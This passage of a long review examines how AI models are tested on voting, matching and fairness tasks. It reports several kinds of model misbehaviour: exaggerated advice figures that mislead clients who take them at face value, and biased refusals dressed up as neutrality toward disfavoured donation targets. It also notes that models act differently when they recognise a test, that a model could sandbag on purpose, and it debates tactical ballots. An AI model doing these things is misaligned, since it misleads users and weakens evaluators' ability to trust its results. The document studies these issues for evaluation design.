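The models instead mostly announced the true number plus b, so 0.50 became 0.62. Telling them to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the prompt gave the right number of intervals, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and b, while the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were able to act strategically but not inclined to do so unasked.

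They also point out that vagueness wouldn't have paid. Their simulated client was a statistical program that had learned how much the adviser exaggerates and corrected for it. Against this client, the adviser's loss from an exact but inflated figure is b² = 0.0144. Sending one of the two intervals would cost it

0.0144 + (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 ≈ 0.050,

more than three times as much. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would still avoid vagueness when it was profitable.

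The word "truthful" in the title is also generous, because a client who took 0.62 at face value would do exactly what the adviser wanted. The message is harmless only if the client corrects for the bias. Otherwise it is a successful lie, and many users of an AI adviser probably wouldn't make that correction.

### What an assistant owes the voter and the group

Suppose the club member who ranks B, C, A asks an assistant to cast her plurality vote. If it votes honestly, her last choice, A, wins. People disagree about whether the assistant should vote for C instead.

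One side starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that developers should train an AI agent to be loyal to its principal except where an action would break the law. Voting for C breaks no law, and the member could do it herself. She may not think to ask for it, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that a general duty of loyalty should spare users from writing instructions for every contingency. It also concedes that applying the legal duty to AI is far from straightforward.

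Honesty towards others can also harm the person an agent represents. *Loyal Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that deal with outside parties, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent must stay loyal to that person even when the other party pushes back. Under the Boston mechanism, a parent whose assistant reports their true ranking of schools may lose a place to a family whose assistant misreports theirs.

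The other side sees a ballot as a contribution to a joint decision. The other members take her ballot as a statement of what she wants, and they may have agreed to vote honestly. If assistants differ in skill, members with better ones gain influence over the result. Tactical votes can also cancel out. A member who ranks C, B, A may have an assistant that votes for B as the likely stronger challenger. If our member's assistant votes for C, the totals return to 4, 3 and 2, and A still wins.

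A false ballot can harm the group, help it or make no difference. The voting benchmark measures group welfare by everyone's true rankings, which amounts to adding up Borda points. In the table, the plurality manipulation leaves welfare unchanged (8 points for A, 8 for C), the instant-runoff one raises it from 8 to 11, and the Copeland one lowers it from 11 to 8. A blanket rule against tactical ballots would therefore sometimes leave the group worse off, though a voter who manipulates has no particular reason to check whether the group benefits.

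Part of the disagreement is about whom the assistant must be honest with. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) separates what a principal tells her agent from what the agent reports to the mechanism. An assistant can be completely open with the member and still vote tactically for her. It could tell her that a vote for C would defeat A, her last choice, and let her decide. That seems better than casting a false ballot in her name or silently letting A win. This doesn't settle what an assistant should do when it has to vote without consulting her.

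An assistant that counts the ballots acts for the whole club, so it does not have this excuse for favouring one member. When an assistant casts one member's vote, a high discovery rate under the strategic prompt shows skill. Whether the same rate under the civic prompt is a fault depends on which side of this dispute is right.

Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by choosing a procedure that doesn't reward misreporting. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant can't do better than to submit her honest ranking, so an assistant that applies for her can serve her and be honest with everyone else. For votes among three or more options, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no procedure has this property unless the club accepts a dictator or a lottery.

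## How question format changes the result

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* presents each election to a model under four prompts because it studies, in part, how wording affects votes. Most tests ask each question in only one form, and that form can determine whether a model looks reckless or overcautious.

### Adding "not enough information"

Hosseini and colleagues compared formats in their 2026 study. In the open form of the partial-order questions, a model writes its own answer. In the multiple-choice form, it picks from a list that includes "not enough information to decide". With 150 statements, the percentages of correct answers were:

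| Model | Chain exists, open | Chain exists, with option | No chain, open | No chain, with option | Average, open | Average, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 | 57 | 55 |
| OSS-120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 55 |

With the option, Claude's score on pairs without a chain rose from 0% to 100%, and all four models scored 100% on these pairs. But Claude also chose the option for most of the pairs that did have an answer, so its score on those fell from 100% to 33%. A benchmark that included only pairs without a chain would miss this drop and make the problem look solved.

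The average of the two halves helps to separate two explanations. Let U be the share of unanswerable pairs for which a model says there isn't enough information, and D the share of answerable pairs for which it says the same. If it makes no other mistakes on the answerable pairs, then

average accuracy = 50% + (U − D)/2.

If a model starts abstaining more often, by the same amount on answerable and unanswerable pairs, its average stays the same. The average goes up only if abstention increases more on the unanswerable pairs, which requires the model to tell the two kinds apart.

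For Claude, U rose from 0% to 100% and D from 0% to 67%. About two-thirds of its gain on unanswerable pairs therefore came from a general willingness to abstain. The remaining 33-point gap is probably real, because with 30 questions of each kind, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries.

The option may have brought out an ability Claude already had, rather than making it better at searching for chains. In the open form Claude never abstained on these pairs, and a model that never abstains can't average more than 50%, however well it can tell the pairs apart. An existing ability is the likelier explanation for Gemini, which sometimes noted in the open form that no chain existed and then named a winner anyway. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B already abstained too often, and their averages fell by too little to mean much.

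Hosseini and colleagues report multiple-choice scores on answerable pairs for only one setting, the one with 150 statements. For 50 and 80 statements, and for a variant in which each statement names someone's favourite from a small set, they report scores only on unanswerable pairs. Every model scored 100% on those, but a program that always abstained would too.

The bundle questions are a purer example of changed willingness to abstain. Without a hint, GPT-5.2 got 100% of the answerable comparisons right and 0% of the unanswerable ones. A warning describing the specific kind of gap changed these scores to 73% and 27%. The average stayed at 50%, so GPT-5.2 presumably abstained on about a quarter of the questions of each kind. A more general warning raised Gemini's average from 50% to 70%, but Gemini then got fewer than half of the answerable questions right.

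Listing "not enough information" among the choices hardly changed how three of the four models answered questions about bundles, although all four readily chose it on questions about partial orders. A likely reason is that comparing the best item in each bundle always produces an answer, so a model that uses this rule would not choose "not enough information."

### Permission to say that there is no answer

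A lighter hint is to add "if known" to an open question. This made models admit ignorance more often, but the gain depended on the task and was usually smaller than with multiple choice. When an item was missing from a person's list, GPT-5.2 recognised the gap 0% of the time in an experiment with no hint, 48% in one that showed it only that person's list, and 100% in one whose prompt said "if known". These experiments may differ in other ways too, so "if known" may not explain the whole difference.

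For problems that may have no solution, the equivalent hint is permission to return an empty answer. With this permission, models often miss solutions they would otherwise have found. On strong stability problems with 10 people on each side, Gemini solved 90% of the feasible problems without permission and 70% with it. On the infeasible ones, it scored 0% without permission and 70% with it. Permission therefore raised its average score, but by less than it raised the score on infeasible problems.

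GPT-5.2 also did worse with permission on larger strong-stability problems, solving 23% of the feasible ones with it and 40% without. But on small house-swapping problems, the model did better with permission, finding a strict-core allocation every time, compared with 77% of the time without.

When "none of the above" was added to a list of ready-made outcomes, no model chose it if another option met the requested condition. When no other option met the condition, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 59%, OSS-120B 56% and Claude 3%.

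The difference probably comes from how much work each answer takes. An empty answer doesn't require constructing a matching, which may lead models to give one when the problem is hard. "None of the above" is justified only after rejecting every other option, which takes more work than picking one that looks about right. When a model picked such an option, as Claude almost always did, the outcome usually met a weaker version of the condition.

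### Three questions about one tie

Suppose Ann ranks tea first, with coffee, juice and water tied behind it. Her ranking doesn't determine whether juice is one of her top two drinks. Hosseini and colleagues asked about ties like this in three ways:

- Does juice belong to her top two? The model may answer yes, no or uncertain.
- What are her top two? The question doesn't mention juice.
- List her top two, then say whether juice belongs, yes or no.

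| Model | Answers "uncertain" to the first question | Lists the whole tie for the second | Answers "yes" to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| OSS-120B | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 60 | 90 |

The models' answers differ widely on the first question but look almost identical on the third. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty 63% of the time when the format allowed it, and nearly all of those answers became "yes" when the format didn't.

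Gemini always broke the tie when it made a list, so in this example it would list tea and one other drink. If it had also broken the tie for the third question, without regard to juice, it would often have answered "no". It answered "yes" every time, so naming an item in the question seems to have changed either how Gemini handled the tie or which item it kept.

A "yes" is defensible if "top two" includes everything tied for second place. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the models lack a stable answer or sensibly adapt to what each question seems to require.

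### Everyday language

Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the models fill gaps only because the test looks like a programming exercise. They cut each prompt down to one person's ranking and wrote it in three ways. The first was the original list of codes, such as C9 and C33. The second put the codes into a sentence about what the person likes most, next and so on. The third replaced the codes with real dishes and described someone choosing a meal.

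Rewriting the lists did not reduce silent completion. In all three versions, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B missed nearly every undetermined bundle comparison but answered all the matched determined ones correctly. Everyday language did not help with items missing from a list either. On those questions, GPT-5.2 scored 48%, 50% and 42% in the three versions, and OSS-120B scored 50%, 53% and 33%.

Given the control, the notation is probably not the cause, at least for these two models. The control doesn't cover conversations in which a person mentions likes and dislikes over several messages and sometimes changes her mind.

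Chance is an equally poor explanation. With Claude and OSS-120B, users can lower the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Neither model abstained on any of 60 undetermined bundle comparisons, either at the normal temperature or at zero.

### What counts as an answer

A program has to extract an answer from each response before marking it, and researchers have to decide what to do with responses the program can't use. Those decisions can change a score as much as the wording of the question can.

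When Hosseini and colleagues did not give models permission to return an empty answer, a model might still signal that a problem was impossible, for example by writing "None" for each partner. They therefore counted any response to an infeasible problem as correct unless it timed out or contained a valid one-to-one allocation. Under this rule, GPT-5.2 got credit on about 43% of 180 infeasible problems, including 83% of the larger ones about super stability. But it never explicitly declared any of them impossible, so the credit was for broken or incomplete matchings.

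Timeouts can make a score too low. When allowed to return an empty answer, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 19 of 30 small infeasible problems about strong stability, timed out on 9 and got 2 wrong. Its score is 63% counting timeouts as errors and 90% excluding them. The lower figure is more useful to someone who needs an answer within the 20-minute limit, but the higher one better shows how far to trust an answer that arrives.

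The strategic-voting benchmark counts an unreadable ballot as an honest vote so that a model can't gain from a malformed response. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore have a discovery rate and a false-manipulation rate of zero, just like a perfectly honest voter. To separate the two cases, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* reports the rate of invalid ballots separately. Its parser accepts variations in commas, arrows and line breaks but rejects a response with two conflicting final ballots.

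Retries raise scores even when a model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In the feedback experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, a problem counted as solved if any of up to three attempts was right.

If a model returned an empty answer to a feasible problem, the checking program also replied that a solution existed. A model could start every problem with an empty answer, which would be correct for the infeasible problems and would reveal that the others had solutions. The final score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recognise an impossible request, and first attempts are a better one.

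### When format changes an apparent preference

Format effects are harder to notice in tests of disposition, because there is no right answer to compare with. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both now old, repeat a vote by 180 students on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on projects in Zurich. They ran each model 180 times per condition and added up the votes for each of the 24 projects.

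Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of projects is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. Reversing the project list gave LLaMA-2 a collective ranking with a tau of −0.2 against its original one, meaning that about 60% of the pairs had switched order. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list. Each vote came with a convincing explanation, so reading the votes one by one would not have revealed the problem.

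The voting method also affected the rankings. Depending on the method, voters approved any number of projects, chose five, ranked five or distributed ten points. Average agreement between the rankings from different methods was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 often handed out more than ten points, and the researchers rescaled its votes to give each equal weight.

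Giving GPT-4 a persona, a description of one student's district and interests, brought its choices closer to that student's. The overlap (shared projects divided by all projects that either had chosen) rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A model that votes for a student *should* respond to a description of her, but not to the order of the list, which is unrelated to what she wants. With the persona, however, GPT-4 favoured the student's own district and interests more strongly than real students favoured theirs.

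The usual remedy for order effects is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found a flaw in this method. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and asked for a single letter, 40 times per dilemma, with the labels swapped half the time. The strength of a model's leaning is the average of 2|P − 0.5| over the dilemmas, where P is the share of answers that favour one side. It is 0 if the model splits evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always picks the same side of each dilemma.

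On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the original labels and in all 20 with the labels swapped. Because it picked the same letter whatever the letter stood for, its P was exactly 0.5, which could be mistaken for a balanced, thoughtful view. A program that gives the same answer every time also averages 50% on the partial-order questions, but there the score correctly counts against it.

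When Won and colleagues accessed Opus through a command-line program, it mostly gave the same letter under both labellings on 61% of the dilemmas, and its leaning measured 0.34. When they connected to it directly and enabled reasoning, the share of such dilemmas fell to 22% and the leaning rose to 0.64, although the change of connection alone accounted for the rise in the leaning. They claim only that the lower figure for the leaning was invalid, not that the higher one is the model's true leaning. Their measure of which *side* a model favours is more robust, because a model that always gives the same letter doesn't count as favouring either side.

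Prompts that allow only "A" or "B", like the examples in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), make researchers more likely to confuse indifference with a bias toward one letter. An indifferent model can express its indifference only by splitting its answers between the two options, and a model that always picks the same letter produces the same split when the labels are swapped.

It isn't always clear whether models favour a letter or a position. If A always comes first, swapping the answer texts doesn't show which one a model favours. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that the direction of the bias is still disputed and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when researchers can access a model only through a text interface.

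Even a single model's order bias can change direction with the question format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that most order effects were small, but GPT-5-mini favored the last option by up to 23.3 percentage points on yes/no questions and the first by up to 15.8 points when it restated its verdict freely. Correcting for the bias measured in one format would have made the bias in the other worse.

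Order can also change the strength of a preference without changing its general pattern. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features. Swapping the order of the two alternatives changed the estimates for the larger models, but the estimates stayed similar in size. The smaller models' choices showed so much order bias that the statistical model used to make the estimates could not be fitted to them.

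Wording can matter as much as order. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether 106 models agree more when a question ends in "right?". When the question named both options, adding the tag lowered agreement by 1.4 points on average, but the direction of the effect varied by model. When the question asked whether one option was good enough, the tag lowered agreement by 17 points, and no model showed a significant increase. Part of the reason for the larger drop is that models agreed more often with the "good enough" question without the tag, so agreement had more room to fall.

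Some rewordings have little effect on a model's answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two countries it preferred, in settings such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Across 63,000 answers per wording, paraphrasing the instructions shifted the model's answers far less than changing the setting did.

### Controls

Every unanswerable question needs an answerable counterpart built from the same rankings and asked in the same format. The answerable questions can be used to identify models that abstain too much, but not to detect a shortcut like the best-item rule, which gets every answerable bundle comparison right.

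When a question has a right answer, shuffling the options is enough to control for a bias toward one letter, because a model that always picks the same letter then scores no better than chance. When measuring preferences, researchers also have to publish the results for each order and, where possible, vary labels and positions separately.

Each question should also come in several phrasings, at least one with an explicit option to abstain and one without. Leaving the option out better shows what a model does unprompted, since few users add "if known" to their questions. Including it better tests whether the model can recognise that it lacks the information to answer.

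Finally, results should be reported separately for each model, question type and format. Hosseini and colleagues compared open and multiple-choice versions of undetermined questions in 79 combinations of model and task, and found a clear difference in 39. An average over all 79 would hide this split. Each separate result needs enough responses, because even 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%. With 30 responses per combination, a single task with two kinds of question, three phrasings and two option orders takes 360 responses per model.

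## How training exposure affects scores

Shuffling the options and varying the wording won't help if a model learned the answer in training. The huge collections of text used for training can include test questions, worked solutions and discussions of what makes a good answer. Contamination is exposure in training to test items, or to material similar enough to raise a model's score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

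Four kinds of training exposure affect scores on preference-reasoning benchmarks. Using newly generated random problems keeps the model from benefiting from two of them, but doesn't change the effect of the other two.

| Exposure to | What the model can do with it | Do fresh random problems prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | Repeat a stored answer | Yes |
| Textbook examples | Repeat the answer to a well-known example | Yes |
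| The standard algorithm | Run a procedure it has practised | No |
| Expected answers to questions about values | Give the answer that people approve of | No |

### What fresh problems rule out

A program can draw new rankings after a model's training has ended. A matching market with ten people on each side has (10!)²⁰, or about 10¹³¹, possible preference profiles, so the model has almost certainly never seen the one it gets. But five voters who rank three options can produce only 6⁵ = 7,776 sets of ballots, so a new election this small can repeat one from a textbook.

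Publishing problems also lets later models train on them. Hosseini and colleagues announced that they would release the questions from their 2025 matching study, so newer models may have seen them in training. An easy check is to draw new preference profiles in the same way and compare the scores. A model that does much better on the published problems has probably memorised some of them.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as reproducing previously seen text almost word for word, which typically works only if the question has hardly changed. A model that learned deferred acceptance from many textbooks and runs it correctly on new rankings is doing more than that. Whether its exposure to the method counts as contamination depends on what the score is for. The exposure matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can reason through an unfamiliar problem, but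 not to someone who needs apprentices matched.

Test items and practice material are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Developers try to remove test questions from training data, mostly by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded versions of the same problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which are public, and found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder coding benchmark. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

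To measure how much such material can help, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, while training on texts that merely resembled the problems barely changed the score. Even at four equivalents per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the half not used in training rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no equivalents of MuSR problems in the data they searched, so this is an estimate of how much exposure at that rate could raise a score, not of how much it raised any published score.

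Most of these gains did not carry over to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call them "shallow generalization". The evidence on this point is weaker because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR.

Under their broad definition of an equivalent, one problem duplicates another if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A worked example of deferred acceptance could therefore duplicate thousands of random matching problems, including ones that nobody has generated yet.

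### Well-known algorithms and less familiar goals

In the 2026 study of GPT-5.2 and three other models, accuracy depended heavily on which outcome the prompt asked for. When the rankings were complete and had no ties, the models did best on stability, the core and Pareto optimality, each of which has a standard algorithm. They did worse on utilitarian outcomes, which minimize the sum of everyone's ranks, and on rank-maximal outcomes, which give as many people as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. For four people, three first choices and one third choice is better by the rank-maximal standard than two first choices and two second choices, although the ranks sum to 6 in both cases.

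With 30 people, most models still did well on the outcomes that have a standard algorithm. On utilitarian and rank-maximal outcomes, accuracy fell close to zero for every model except GPT-5.2. Accuracy was in between on egalitarian outcomes, which make the worst rank anyone receives as good as possible. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept reasonable accuracy on these when allocating houses, but all four models failed in two-sided matching.

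Hosseini and colleagues suggest that familiarity from training matters more here than computational difficulty. They infer this from the models' behaviour and did not measure how often any of these algorithms appears in the training data, which the developers of the four models have not published.

There is a good case for the other explanation. All these outcomes have efficient algorithms, but some are much longer than others when a model has to work through them in text. For 30 people, choosing in turn takes 30 steps, and deferred acceptance with random rankings takes about 120 proposals. The Hungarian algorithm, the usual method for finding the lowest total of ranks, needs a number of elementary operations that grows with the cube of the number of people, and 30³ is 27,000. This algorithm is a staple of optimisation courses, so a model could know it well and still be unable to carry it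 out in text.

Testing models on a short but unfamiliar procedure would separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem choose from three desks in that order. Each takes their *second* favourite of the desks left, except Cem, who takes the last one. Ann and Ben both rank the window desk first, the corner second and the door third, so Ann takes the corner, Ben the door and Cem the window. This rule needs one step per person, as ordinary choosing in turn does, so if models did much worse on it, length couldn't be the reason. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on preference problems.

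One result in the study looks more like overreliance on a familiar method. Top trading cycles, the standard algorithm for swapping houses, always gives a Pareto-optimal allocation when nobody's ranking contains a tie, but may not when there are ties. Suppose Ann likes her own flat and Ben's equally, while Ben prefers Ann's. If the algorithm breaks Ann's tie in favour of her own flat, both stay put, although a swap would help Ben without making Ann worse off. The models kept using top trading cycles when there were ties. They still found allocations in the weak core, for which the algorithm still works, but did worse on Pareto optimality in the same problems.

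GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake with the strict core. With 10 people, it often broke ties so that a long trading cycle could close, and 29 of the 30 allocations it found this way were correct. With 30 people, half of its 60 answers exactly matched what top trading cycles produces when every tie goes to the first house listed, and none of those was in the strict core.

Knowing an algorithm's name helps even less. When GPT-5.2 had to find super-stable matchings with 30 people on each side, it usually named the right published algorithm but asserted a result without working through the steps. It succeeded in one of 60 attempts.

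### Practice on ten thousand markets

The 2025 matching study directly tested how training on worked solutions affects scores. Hosseini and colleagues generated 10,000 markets with 5 to 50 people on each side, ran deferred acceptance on each with a Python program, and wrote out every step. They then fine-tuned three open reasoning models on these solutions and tested them on the benchmark's 300 profiles. The table shows the percentage of stable matchings before and after fine-tuning.

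| Model | 10 a side | 20 a side | 50 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 3 → 55 | 0 → 44 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 19 → 51 | 0 → 41 | 0 → 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 83 → 100 | 24 → 100 | 0 → 0 |

After training on worked solutions to random practice markets, QwQ-32B went from well behind the best model in the study to a perfect score on markets with 20 people on each side. It could not have memorized the answers, because the practice markets were random. It could already name deferred acceptance before the training, so the worked solutions probably taught it to carry out the procedure.

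The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem of large inputs, but their set-up may partly explain the zeros. They limited each training text to 10,000 tokens. A market with 50 people a side has 100 rankings of 50 names, or 5,000 names, and a name such as W37 with its comma takes at least two tokens, so the rankings alone would use up the limit. Unless the researchers got round this, the largest practice markets were cut off before the solution began, and the models had little chance to learn from them.

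This is a useful gain in competence. An assistant with a 100% success rate at this size is better for the apprentices than one with 24%, however it got there. But the researchers trained and tested separately for each task, so their results don't show whether a model trained to make matchings also got better at other tasks, such as spotting a blocking pair. Spiesberger and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it did.

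The study also offers no evidence that training changed what the models would choose. The practice solutions all gave the proposing side its best stable matching. Thousands of such examples may or may not make a model more likely to favour proposers when nobody has specified a goal. Testing this would have required offering the models several defensible matchings before and after training. The rise in score from 24% to 100% doesn't show a large improvement in alignment, because the question stated the goal both times.

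### Changing the rule

If a model has learned a standard rule, new ballots won't show whether it can follow any other. A test can instead keep the ballots and change the rule. In a constructed example using the nine-ballot election, four voters rank A, B, C; two rank B, C, A; and three rank C, B, A. The test replaces the Borda count's 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and last place with 5, 1 and 0.

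| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda: 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Altered: 5, 1, 0 | 20 | 17 | 17 | A |

A model that recognises a points system and repeats the Borda result will answer B and be wrong. The winner changes because a second place is now worth only 1/5 of a first, below the 2/7 at which A and B tie. The arithmetic is about equally easy in both versions, so it would be unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

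A also wins the example under plurality, so a model that counted only first places would pass. Asking for all three totals would catch this, because plurality gives 4, 2 and 3 instead of 20, 17 and 17. A second question that awards 5, 4 and 0 points would also catch it, because B then wins with 38 points to C's 23 and A's 20. Wrong totals also help identify the mistake. A model that reports 8, 11 and 8 has used the Borda count, while one that reports 20, 16 and 17 has followed the new rule but made an arithmetic error.

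Researchers have tried the same idea on arithmetic. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) redefined the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20. On its problems with altered premises, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Both models are small, and accuracy may have fallen partly because unusual rules are harder to apply. *MatheMagic* (2025) addresses this objection by counting how often a wrong answer is the one that ordinary arithmetic would give. Even the larger models it tested reverted to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain, and weaker ones did so more, even after many examples of the new rule.

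The best recent evidence linking this behaviour to memory comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words in each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people, by contrast, scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

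Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models had memorised the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more fully a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Exposure can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, and an unusual election that resembles a famous one might be harder for a model than one that doesn't.

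None of the nine models used extended reasoning in this experiment, whereas preference benchmarks mostly test models that do. Extended reasoning may help, but *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that even reasoning models answered an altered puzzle with the solution to the original about a fifth of the time. The nine models also differ a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on the riddles, had the smallest drop in score and usually switched to a literal reading when the trick was removed.

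Preference benchmarks could easily adopt altered rules, because their checking programs can apply a made-up points system as readily as the Borda count. Passing would show that a model can follow a rule it is given, which is most of what competence means here. The club's assistant that favours A would pass too, and a rule that awards 5, 1 and 0 points would probably help A.

### Knowing which answer people approve of

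Exposure makes scores on values questions misleading in a different way. A model that has learned how to count votes can count them, but a model that has learned that people approve of equal shares can give the approved answer to a question about fairness, which may or may not match how it would distribute goods.

Some disposition tests use published material. Hosseini and Khanna's division problems, for example, date from 2007, so the models may have been trained on them along with an account of what people chose. New numbers would stop a model from repeating those particular divisions, but it would still have learned from essays on justice, economics textbooks and human ratings of its earlier answers that some replies to "What is the fairest allocation?" sound better than others.

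Training exposure may explain why GPT-4o and Claude chose differently from a menu once the options had labels such as "maximin". Its influence is limited, though, since the four models produced equal divisions much less often than people did.

Learned answers can be sincere. Developers train models on examples of good conduct because they hope the models will behave accordingly, and sometimes they do. But the test can't distinguish a model that has acquired a value from one that has learned only the words for it, because both give the same reply, even when the program changes the goods, the people and the points.

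### Recognising a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and answer differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers can test for this awareness by showing a model conversation transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. Recent frontier models can do this with accuracy well above chance. Researchers can also look for remarks in a model's reasoning that the situation seems artificial, which developers have found in their own safety tests. In some of those tests, models behaved better when they had made such remarks. In others, bad behaviour became somewhat more common when developers dampened the internal activity linked to recognising a test.

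These measurements of test awareness are rough, because a model can notice a test without saying so, and it can mention the possibility without acting on it. A model that answers well is not always doing so because it suspects a test.

Preference-reasoning benchmarks are easy to recognise. The prompts in the 2026 study describe the model as an expert in algorithms, present an "instance" of an allocation problem, label the people A1 and A2, and specify a fixed answer format. Few people would word a request for help with a seating plan this way. Problems generated with new rankings use the same template, so they are just as easy to recognise.

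Whether a model knows it is being tested matters fairly little for a test of competence. Recognising the test doesn't make a model able to find a stable matching, although a model that can find one could fail on purpose. Recognition matters much more for a test of disposition, because a model only needs to know which option is approved to choose it from a menu. If the club's assistant behaves well only when it recognises a test, it will choose the members' rule every time in the benchmark, however many new elections the program draws.

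Disguising the test is a better remedy than replacing its questions with new ones. The everyday version of the bundle questions, about a person choosing a meal, partly does this. But most people would still suspect a test if they were given someone's complete ranking of 50 dishes and asked whether she would rather have sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya.

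## Whether measured preferences predict conduct outside the test

Even a well-disguised test shows only what a model chose in the test. To count as evidence of a disposition, the choice should predict what the model does when nobody asks about its preferences. Suppose an assistant says in a test that A is the best of a club's three candidates, A, B and C. If it is disposed to favour A, it may recommend A to members who ask for advice, or write a better leaflet for A than for C. If it does neither, its test answer hardly matters to the club.

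### Advice, refusals and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for links between measured preferences and conduct in five frontier models from two unnamed companies. They chose 72 entities of an undisclosed kind that someone might donate to, and asked each model which of two has the more positive impact on the world. They covered all 2,556 pairs five times, alternating the order, and turned the answers into a score for each entity, much as chess ratings summarise wins and losses.

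Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 means identical rankings, and about 0 means unrelated ones). The models could also sort the entities alphabetically almost without error, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences.

The researchers then measured behaviour in separate conversations:

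| What the model had to do | Link with its preferences |
|---|---|
| Advise a lottery winner which of two entities should get $1,000 | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Give donation advice without wording that discourages refusals | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five, 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answer reading questions to win a prize for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models (0.55 and 0.64), slightly less accurate in one (−0.24), no clear link in two |
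| Do research or computer-security tasks to earn an entity a donation | No clear difference in any model |

The advice results are less impressive than the correlations suggest. The preference question was which entity does the most good, and the donation question was which one should get the money. Anyone who thinks donations should go where they do the most good would answer both the same way. The prompt for dividing $100,000 even asked for more money to go to "more useful" entities. These results show that the models judge consistently across different wordings, but not that the judgments influence anything else.

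The refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to express a view by refusing. Slama and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. The stated reasons also varied with preference. Three models called the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. The models appealed to neutrality more often for the less-preferred entities. A user who got such a refusal could not tell that the model's opinion of the entity had affected it.

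Preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. One model's accuracy on reading questions rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 60 more correct answers out of 9,427. Its correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not how much. Another model's negative correlation did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance on these questions but did on a second set.

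The results from the longer tasks can't rule out an effect this small. They cover only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, with 1,325 attempts on each side for the research tasks, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points would probably be hard to distinguish from noise.

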